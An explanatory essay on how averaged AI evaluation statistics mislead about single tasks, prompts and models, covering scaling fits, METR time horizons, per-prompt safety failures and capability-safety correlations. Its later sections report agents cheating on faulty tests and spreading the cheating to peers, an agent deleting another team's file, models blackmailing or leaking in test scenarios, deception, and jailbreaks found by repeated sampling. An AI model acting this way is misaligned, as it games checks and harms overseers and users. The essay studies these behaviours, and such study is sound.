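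Canale measured the burden of correcting Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computing power needed scaled as *N*<sup>−0.05</sup> for false answers and *N*<sup>0.48</sup> for risky stated dispositions. Both exponents are below 1, so on these fits the burden grows more slowly than the model. But the slopes between neighbouring sizes rose towards 1 among the largest models. A mixture would produce this pattern, but Canale tested too few sizes to establish the cause. Canale recommends reporting the slope between the largest sizes beside the overall fit, and makes no claim about frontier models.

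### Jagged tasks with a smooth average

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) shows that individual curves can look nothing like their average. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering, formal proofs and games. Five AI agents each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours per attempt, while an automated judge scored their progress. Some curves rose smoothly, but others had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs or setbacks. In one attempt to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points.

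Averaged over all the tasks, each agent's score closely followed a "log-sigmoid" curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*<sub>max</sub>/(1 + (*t*<sub>mid</sub>/*t*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, *t*<sub>mid</sub> is when the average reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. The curve accounted for 99.8% of the variance on average. The fit improved steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks. They describe the law as a pattern in the population of tasks.

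They theorize that each task consists of many small parts and that completing some parts helps the agent complete others. If tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, averaging across them removes the jaggedness and leaves the log-sigmoid. They expect the law to fail where tasks have strong bottlenecks or very different midpoints or speeds.

However, the same average could arise without any gradual learning. Suppose the agent's score on a task jumps once from zero to full marks, and the logarithms of the jump times follow a logistic distribution. The average is then exactly a log-sigmoid. *S*<sub>max</sub> would depend on the share of tasks the agent ever solves, and β would describe how closely the jump times cluster, not how quickly the agent improves on any task. The quality of the fit does not favour either explanation. Nor is it strong evidence for the log-sigmoid, since three other S-shaped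 curves had errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid.

An agent's best score can rise without any learning, because more attempts give it more chances to be lucky. *EdgeBench* tested for this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best of the separate runs averaged 36.1, so experience did help, which the averaged learning curve alone could not have shown.

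### Abilities that appear in some training runs and not others

Averages over training runs can hide similar jumps. Each run has a random seed, which determines things like the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In an experiment reported in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many models of each size on addition, varying only the seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The scaling curve could show a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on which seed the researchers followed from size to size.

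*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same pattern for many language tasks. A run tends to either solve a task reliably or fail completely, and larger models succeed more often. The researchers studied ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found that an ability appears abruptly when the model learns an attention pattern the task requires, and that the timing is partly random.

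Suppose, as an invented example, that a run scores 95 if it learns an ability and 5 if it does not:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that learn the ability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Average score | 23 | 50 | 77 |

The average rises steadily, but no run scores 23, 50 or 77. If a developer trains one model of each size with independent seeds, the scores have a 64% chance of making a single jump from 5 to 95, which looks like an ability that emerges at a particular scale. They also have a 20% chance of falling at some point as the models get larger.

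A developer forecasting a dangerous ability who can afford only one run at the largest size needs the probability that this run will acquire the ability. The developer can estimate that probability from a smooth average if they know that scores are all-or-nothing, but it would be a mistake to read the average of 77 as a prediction of mediocre ability. The evidence so far comes from small models, so it does not establish how often frontier models' abilities depend on the seed.

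An average over many abilities can also be smooth within one run. If a model has an independent 50% chance of learning each of 100 abilities, it will learn about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the total is predictable even though which abilities it learns is not. If many abilities depend on the same attention pattern, they will tend to appear together and the total will be less predictable.

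### One slope for thousands of models

Even the direction of a scaling trend may differ between the average and a particular case. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It estimated how much scores rise with the logarithm of model size, and let this slope vary with the benchmark, the model's architecture, who submitted it and how its developers tuned it.

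The square of the average slope was 1.12 times the variance of the slopes, so their standard deviation was about 94% of their mean. If the slopes are normally distributed, then by the opposite-sign formula from earlier, scores fall with size in about 15% of contexts. The benchmark was the largest single source of variation, at 30%, followed by the submitter at 17% and the architecture at 13%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that an average scaling law "would be misleading".

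They also estimated a general factor, which represents what performance on all six benchmarks has in common. It rose with model size much more consistently than the raw scores did. Its slope reliability was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the raw scores, although the two figures are not exactly comparable. After accounting for the general factor, the part of performance specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, still rose clearly with size, while the parts specific to the other five benchmarks barely changed. The claim that larger models are more capable in general is therefore well supported for these models, but it does not establish how much a larger model will improve on a given benchmark.

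### What a time horizon implies about one task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises each model's ability with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, which fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the estimated time skilled people need for each task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

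A model with a one-hour horizon may have an even chance of solving each one-hour task, or it may always solve half of those tasks and never solve the rest. The fitted curve is the same in both cases, but someone who wants to delegate a particular task needs to know which is true. Retrying a failed task would often help in the first case but never in the second.

METR ran models repeatedly on the same tasks, so its data can help distinguish these cases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs. If the fitted curve gave the correct probability for every task and the attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Much of the apparent unreliability in the pooled curve therefore comes from differences between tasks.

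Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so "an 80% chance of success" can refer to a task of average difficulty or to a random task. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random task. Moss first argued that METR's published figure of 15 minutes described tasks of average difficulty and so overstated what models could do. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the random-task meaning because it includes all tasks of each length, and Moss withdrew the claim about their method. The size of the gap is uncertain. A statistician who works with METR used the random-task definition in a different model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

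Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and found that it hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In a METR (2026) note, one of the method's main authors warns that a horizon of *X* hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than *X* hours. Some work requires success rates of 98% or more, and horizons vary greatly between fields. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

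### Do agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on?

Several analysts have used the shape of the pooled curve to infer what happens during a task. They treat the curve as a survival curve and calculate the hazard, which is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute of work (measured in human time). Their fits suggested that the hazard declines, as if agents became less likely to fail the further they got.

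Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose each task has a constant hazard λ, so that an agent completes a task of length *t* with probability e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If λ is exponentially distributed across tasks with mean *m*, the average success rate is 1/(1 + *mt*). This is the same calculation that turned exponential forgetting into a power function, and it gives a logistic curve in log *t*, as in METR's fits. The hazard computed from this average falls as *t* grows, even though the hazard within every task is constant. Zhao also proves that a rising hazard within tasks could produce the same curve.

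Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. With a constant hazard, two independent runs both succeed with probability e<sup>−2λ*t*</sup>, which is the chance that one run would succeed on a task twice as long. This holds for every λ, so it also holds for the average across tasks. If the hazard changes within a task, suppose the probability of success is exp(−*Zt*<sup>*k*</sup>), where the difficulty *Z* varies between tasks. Requiring two successes then doubles the exponent, which is equivalent to multiplying *t* by 2<sup>1/*k*</sup>. Researchers can therefore estimate *k* by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two. The hazard falls during a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

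In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval supported a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the intervals for all five frontier models supported a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. Results from the newer release were less clear. Only five frontier models had enough runs from different batches, and three of the five intervals supported a rising hazard. None did when Zhao used all runs but only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

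These results assume that runs of a given task are independent, that *Z* has the same distribution for short and long tasks, and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. Without the last assumption, a high *k* might only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. To tell the difference, researchers would need to test versions of the same task at several lengths.

Zhao's estimates also help answer the question about delegation. For a logistic curve, the chance that two runs both succeed on the same task at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2<sup>β/*k*</sup>), where β is the steepness of the curve in log *t*. With β near 1 and the median estimates of *k* for frontier models, this is 41–43%. It would be 25% if the model had a 50% chance on every task of that length, and 50% if it always solved half of the tasks and always failed the rest. Frontier models seem to be much closer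 to the second case.

### What averages predict well

The same averages can accurately forecast average results for a similar collection of tasks. *EdgeBench* used only the first 6.5 hours of each agent's average curve to predict the remaining 5.5 hours, with a typical error of less than one point out of 100 for all five agents. An organisation that runs hundreds of varied tasks could plan around such a forecast, but someone with one stalled task could not use it to decide whether to wait another hour.

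METR's figures are likewise better evidence of a trend than of any model's exact ability. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. But the horizons of successive models span several orders of magnitude, so errors of this size have little effect on the estimated growth rate. In the January note, METR's author stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months but puts much less weight on any single model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian changed many individual estimates but do not dispute the exponential trend.

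The trend can be useful even if it doesn't show how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's logistic curve to mathematical programming problems, along with a curve that assumes success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude, so either is adequate for comparing models on those problems.

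Extrapolating far beyond the data is riskier, even for an average. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and all four matched the existing data about equally well. Ordinary exponential growth gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for when models would reach a 50% horizon of 125 years. A curve with accelerating growth gave July 2028 to March 2032, and one that levels off almost never reached that horizon.

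## What does a model's average failure rate say about a given prompt?

A model's per-response failure rate is the share of its sampled responses that fail, pooled over prompts. Suppose two models both have a rate of 1%. The first fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while the second always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. If we pick a prompt at random and send it 100 times, the first model has a 63% chance of failing at least once, and the second has a 1% chance.

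### Even and concentrated failures

Let *p* be the chance that one response to a given prompt fails. As with repeated attempts at a mathematics problem, the chance of at least one failure in *N* independent responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This table compares the even model, where *p* is 1% for every prompt, with the concentrated one:

| | Even model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| One response to a random prompt fails | 1% | 1% |
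| At least one of 100 responses to the same prompt fails | 63% | 1% |
| At least one response fails when 100 random prompts get one each | 63% | 63% |
| Both of two responses to the same prompt fail | 0.01% | 1% |
| At least two of three responses to the same prompt fail | 0.03% | 1% |

A test with one response per prompt cannot distinguish these two models, however many prompts it has, because the number of failures follows the same distribution for both. Two responses per prompt are enough, just as asking annotators the same question twice distinguishes those who answer by coin toss from those who hold fixed, opposing opinions.

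The two models are also the extreme cases. If the pooled rate is *m*, the chance that a random prompt produces at least one failure in *N* responses lies between *m* and 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The upper limit holds because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is a prompt's own failure rate, bends downwards, so differences between prompts can only lower its average. The average can't drop below *m* because the curve never falls below *p*.

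The even model is riskier when someone can repeat a request and needs only one success. A person who wants instructions for a particular weapon can keep regenerating the response, and after 100 tries the even model will probably have complied. It is also riskier for a company that runs one fixed prompt all day and could not survive a single failure.

The concentrated model is worse when people can find and share the failing prompts. An attacker who tries 100 different prompts has a 63% chance of at least one success with either model, but only the concentrated model then gives him a prompt that works every time. It is also worse for an honest user whose routine request happens to be one of the failing prompts. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut her failure rate to 0.03% with the even model, but wouldn't help with the concentrated one. But a developer can reduce the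 concentrated model's failures by finding and blocking the bad prompts, which wouldn't work for the even model because its failures are spread across all prompts.

### What 150 responses per prompt revealed

Real models fall between these extremes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested two small models on all 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by the risks that regulations and company policies mention. They sampled five responses to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run. The last two rows of this table are calculations from the pooled rates:

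| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 responses each | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 responses each | 1,554 | 290 |
| Expected with 150 if failures were even | all 5,694 | about 3,500 |
| Expected with 150 if failures were fully concentrated | about 430 | about 36 |

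Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the pooled rate, which hardly changed with more responses. But they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen later failed, and more than two-thirds of those on which Gemma did. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen passed five times out of five, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the longer run. For Gemma it was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%). Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures.

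The share of prompts that fail at least once therefore means little without the number of responses per prompt. For Qwen, it was 14% with five responses and 27% with 150, and it would probably keep rising with more. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 responses on average has an 86% chance of passing 150 times in a row. At the usual 95% confidence limit, a prompt that passes five times out of five could still have a failure probability as high as 45%, and one that passes 150 times out of 150 could have a failure probability as high as 2%.

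The count of failing prompts is also much more sensitive than the pooled rate to scoring mistakes. A language model judged every response, and Broadwater and Broadwater checked it on 200 responses, which one of them scored without seeing its labels. The judge and the human agreed on 80% of them. The human agreed with 81% of the judge's failure labels, and the judge labeled as failures 76% of the responses that the human did. The human counted 96 of the 200 as failures, a far higher share than in the benchmark, so these error rates don't carry over to it directly.

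Some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes, though. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 860, it would flag about 16% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 150 responses, which would account for all of Qwen's hidden failures. One false alarm in 3,900 would be enough to account for Gemma's. Errors this rare would change the pooled rate by about a tenth of a percentage point or less. People would have to read the flagged responses to find out how many are mistakes.

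### Finding the prompts that rarely fail

Broadwater and Broadwater sampled 150 responses to each prompt that Qwen had passed, about 738,000 in total. To reduce the number of responses needed, they trained a classifier on the results of the first five. Its inputs were a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning and 35 features of the text, such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a version of the classifier trained without prompts that had the same kind of aim, then ranked the prompts with no failures so far.

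In the top tenth of Qwen's ranking, 201 of 493 prompts (41%) had hidden failures, compared with 16% overall. For Gemma, 40 of 561 (7.1%) did, compared with 3.8% overall. Testing only the top tenth would have found 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, whereas testing a random tenth would find 10%. A much simpler rule, which ranks prompts by their similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well. For Qwen, its top tenth had 2.4 times the average share of hidden failures, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier.

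If the hidden failures were random false alarms, nothing about the prompts could predict them. The ranking is therefore evidence that many are real, although a judge could also make systematic mistakes on certain kinds of prompt. On a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, each comparison had between 2 and 21 hidden failures, too few to establish how well the method works there.

Researchers can use high scores to choose what to test next, but a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of scores. The score is itself a group statistic, because it estimates the average failure probability of prompts with similar features. Two prompts with the same features get the same score even if one of them never fails.

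### Does light testing underestimate failure?

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) also found failures concentrated in a minority of prompt-model pairs. It sampled three responses to each of about 225 prompts, based on AIRBench's categories, from each of four models. Overall, 14.4% of responses failed, but 81.7% of the pairs had no failures, and several failed all three times. The share with no failures would have been 63% if every pair had failed at the average rate, and 85.6% if each pair had either always or never failed.

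One model failed on 31.9% of responses, yet about two-thirds of its prompts had no failures. That is close to the 68% expected if the model either always or never failed on a given prompt, and about twice the 32% expected if it were equally likely to fail on every prompt. This is partly because Broadwater set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so repeated responses to a prompt were likely to be similar.

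Broadwater then sampled 20 to 100 responses per prompt at three temperatures. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. The scores and the failure rates use different scales, so the number of samples may not be the only reason for the gap.

The study's conclusion that light testing systematically underestimates how often models fail is true of the number of prompts that can fail, but not of the per-response rate. A small sample gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of that rate, and in the later study the rate barely changed between five responses and 150. To predict the total number of incidents, a developer can sample each prompt once and use the rest of the budget for more prompts, but listing the dangerous prompts requires sampling each one many times.

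### How the mix of topics moves the mean

A pooled rate also depends on the mix of prompts, as in the invented safety evaluation of models A and B. The April study and the later one both drew on AIRBench, but Gemma 3n E4B failed on about 7% or more of its responses in the April study and on 0.63% in the later one. The April study took five prompts from each risk category and counted incoherent answers as failures, while the later one used every prompt and did not count plain gibberish. These differences may not explain the whole gap, but neither figure can be the model's general failure rate.

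Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure, HARMONY, to warn readers when a benchmark's mean depends heavily on its mix of questions. In their example, a biology benchmark covers microbes, animals and plants. If most questions concern microbes and a model is good only at those, its average suggests a broad knowledge of biology that the model lacks.

Suppose topic *i* has a share *w*<sub>i</sub> of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is *a*<sub>i</sub>, and μ is the overall accuracy. HARMONY first gives each topic a weight

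*q*<sub>i</sub> ∝ *w*<sub>i</sub> exp(−((*a*<sub>i</sub> − μ)/*b*)²)

where *b* is set by the typical spread of the accuracies and the weights add up to 1. A topic gets a large weight if it is common and the model's accuracy on it is close to the mean. With *k* topics, the score is

HARMONY = −(Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> ln *q*<sub>i</sub>)/ln *k*

This is 1 if all topics have equal weight and 0 if one topic has all of it. Here are three invented versions of the biology benchmark:

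| Share of questions (microbes, animals, plants) | Accuracy on each | Mean | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 90%, 60%, 50% | 83% | 0.07 |
| One-third each | 90%, 60%, 50% | 67% | 0.72 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 83%, 83%, 83% | 83% | 0.58 |

The mean falls by 16 points from the first row to the second, although the model is the same. HARMONY is low for the first version, as it should be. But it is also lower for the third version than for the second, even though the third version's mean equals the model's accuracy on every topic and the second's is off by 7 to 23 points. The score depends on both how balanced the questions are across topics and how even the model's performance is. A low score is a good reason to check the accuracy on each topic, but it doesn't measure how far the mean is from those accuracies.

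Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. Most benchmarks have no agreed list of topics, so they grouped questions on which a model's answer probabilities were similar. Grouping questions by meaning gave similar results. They then removed questions from over-represented groups. Accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, but was fairly stable on BoolQ, which has general yes-or-no questions. However, they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which would tend to produce larger shifts regardless and so weakens the contrast as evidence for the measure.

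If a developer reports a separate failure rate for each topic, readers can reweight the rates to match their own use. But each topic's rate is an average over prompts, and the failures could be spread evenly across those prompts or concentrated in a few.

### When one agent's failure causes another's

The calculations so far assume that responses are independent. Agents that work together can break this assumption, because one agent's output becomes part of another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any task they could not complete.

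These are the results for a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in different situations:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Seeing six honest teammates whose code failed | 14% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |

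The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so the model has no single cheating rate. A developer who tested the model only on its own would not foresee the 94%, and one who saw only the teams might wrongly conclude that it nearly always cheats.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted to always submit honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

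If these two rates were fixed, the pooled rate would depend only on the share of agents with a cheating neighbour. It would be 6% if a tenth of agents had such a neighbour and 23% if half did, but no agent would have a 6% or 23% chance of cheating. That share also depends on how many agents cheated in the previous round, so cheating can reinforce itself even if agents' reactions to what they see stay the same. The pooled rate is therefore a property of the whole network, including its links and starting point. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%.

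The 44% and 2% are group averages too. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and on the second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The difference between the two rates may not be the effect of having a cheating neighbour, because neighbours worked on the same problem, and a problem that tempted one agent to cheat probably tempted those around it. Vaid's controlled experiments are better evidence of cause. When Vaid planted one accepted cheat in a shared record, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

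What a pooled rate implies for a team also depends on whether its agents cheat independently. Suppose 10% of agents cheat and they work in teams of ten. If they cheat independently, 35% of teams have no cheater, and it is practically impossible for all ten agents in a team to cheat. If cheating always spreads to the whole team, 90% of teams have no cheater and everyone cheats in the other 10%. A developer who relies on agents to check one another's work would be safe in the first case but not in the second.

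The second case also provides much less information than the same number of independent agents would. With 100 such teams, the standard error of the 10% is 3 percentage points, compared with just under 1 point for 1,000 independent agents. The same problem affects comparisons between Vaid's networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. The experiment included over 9,000 agent sessions but only 12 networks, so it had little power to show whether that difference was real.

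### What one rate over 25 scenarios leaves open

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports one cheating rate for each of 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. For Gemini 4 Neon it is 8.0%. The model could have cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, the risk of cheating might be low for a company whose work resembles neither of those two scenarios, but a company whose work resembles either one should not use the model for that work.

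A model with a very low average failure rate could still have a serious weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached its 0.8% rate by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in any other. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is for the mean, and the rates for individual scenarios could span a much wider range.

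Faisal reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can check for some of this concentration. The average also gives every scenario the same weight, however common it is in real work, and counts every cheat equally. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. A company may care much more about that deletion than about an agent tampering with its own score.

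The tracker's misuse figures leave a similar gap. Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards have a 5.7% chance of failing within one attempt to get help with chemical weapons. If someone picks one of these attacks at random and repeats it 100 times, the bounds from the start of this section put the chance of at least one success between 5.7% and 99.7%, assuming the attempts are independent.

In Gray Swan's public competitions, where people try to make models break their rules, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages. Of these messages, 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 participants (26%) ever had a success. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If everyone had sent that many, with a 2.8% chance of success each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. So participants must have differed greatly in how many messages they sent or in how likely each message was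 to work, and 2.8% is probably a poor estimate of most participants' chance of success with each message.

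## Do correlations across models hold within one developer's models?

Researchers often test whether more capable models are safer by correlating capability and safety scores across models from many developers. The result describes those models as a group and may not hold for any one developer's models. In a July 2026 audit, the correlation between capability and one kind of safety was −0.16 across 40 models, but it ranged from −1.00 to +0.71 when calculated separately for each of six developers.

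### How researchers correlate safety with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to systematically measure how safety benchmark scores correlate with general capability across models. They suspected that many of these benchmarks mainly measure general capability, which would let a developer present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled each test to have the same mean and variance. They found the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variance, and they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where higher scores always meant safer, and correlated the capability ranking with each safety ranking.

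| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

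For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore rank models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues call the sycophancy correlation "low" because they were looking for benchmarks whose scores rise with capability, but it is strongly negative.

These figures are good evidence about the benchmarks, which is mainly what Ren and colleagues wanted. If capability predicts a model's score on a safety test, a high score is weak evidence of anything besides capability. But they also write that sycophancy gets worse as capability increases. A developer could easily read that as a forecast for its own next model, which would be an ecological inference because it uses differences across models to predict a change within one developer's models.

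Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and several now do. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on a public leaderboard, and concludes that the two are largely decoupled. That is true of the models as a group, but a correlation near zero could also arise if more capable models were safer at some developers and less safe at others.

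### What happened when an audit added newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) first tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Its capability score averages results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. One of its safety tests puts a model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

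A higher score on this test means fewer such acts, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to behave worse. Across the first 21 models with both scores, the correlation was −0.45. Wang and colleagues then added 19 newer models, among which it was +0.07. Across all 40, it was −0.16.

The 95% interval for the correlation is −0.85 to +0.09 for the first 21 models and −0.54 to +0.22 for all 40. The interval for the change between the two estimates is −0.25 to +0.78. All three intervals include zero, so the data do not establish that the correlation is negative or that it weakened. The 40 models include the 21 that prompted the follow-up, so the later figure is not an independent test. A different mix of developers probably does not explain the shift, because subsets of the 40 that kept the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17.

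Even a true correlation of −0.16 would be of little use for predicting which of two particular models is safer. The more capable of two randomly chosen models would be the less safe one only about 55% of the time, by the earlier formula for ranking two units.

The direction of the correlation also depends on the kind of safety measured. Scores on a test of jailbreak resistance had a correlation of +0.34 with capability across 41 models, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60. The capability score also had a correlation of 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks across 20 models, so it is precise enough to predict some outcomes.

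### Comparing models from the same developer

Six developers had at least four models in the enlarged audit. These are the correlations between capability and safety within each:

| Developer | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
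| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted mean | −0.14 | +0.26 | |

For blackmail and leaks, the weighted mean of −0.14 is almost the same as the pooled −0.16, so pooling does not reverse the relation, but it hides the differences between developers. The pooled figure has the wrong sign for OpenAI's models and greatly underestimates the correlation for Qwen's.

The individual figures are unreliable. Even if capability and safety were unrelated, four models would give a perfect correlation of +1 or −1 one time in 12. Together, the six figures for blackmail and leaks are somewhat further from zero than they would usually be by chance. Some of the variation between developers is therefore probably real, but the table is too unreliable to predict how Mistral's next model will behave.

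There is stronger evidence that developers differ in their overall level of safety. o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%, although the three models have almost the same capability score. Among seven developers with at least three models each, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in this safety ranking after an adjustment for capability, and more than half in the jailbreak ranking.

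Other benchmarks also give mixed results within model families. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 points on capability and 0.11 on safety. In *DecepEval* (2026), which tests agents for deception, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates although their capability differed. At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more often than GPT models when the test gave them an inducement.

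*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target, found opposite trends in two model families. In one family, more capable models gamed the target more. The version with 20 billion parameters ran the supplied evaluation, got the real pass rate of 71%, and stopped without examining the script for a way to raise it. In the Qwen 3.6 family, the larger model was much safer. The paper explains that capability can help a model find a shortcut or help it recognise that the shortcut is wrong, depending on which consideration dominates its plan.

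Canale reviewed earlier work on model size and safety and found that most comparisons cover two to five sizes within one family. The results also conflict. In one study, one kind of jailbreak needed fewer examples to work on larger models. In another, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack, and a third found no trend with size.

### Do tests of the same kind of safety agree?

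Correlating capability with "safety" makes sense only if different safety tests measure roughly the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Among the remaining 48, they tested whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in the same order.

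Capability benchmarks with the same label were consistently correlated with each other. Safety benchmarks often were not, and many correlations for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations do not necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Even so, a correlation between capability and one bias benchmark may not hold for another bias benchmark.

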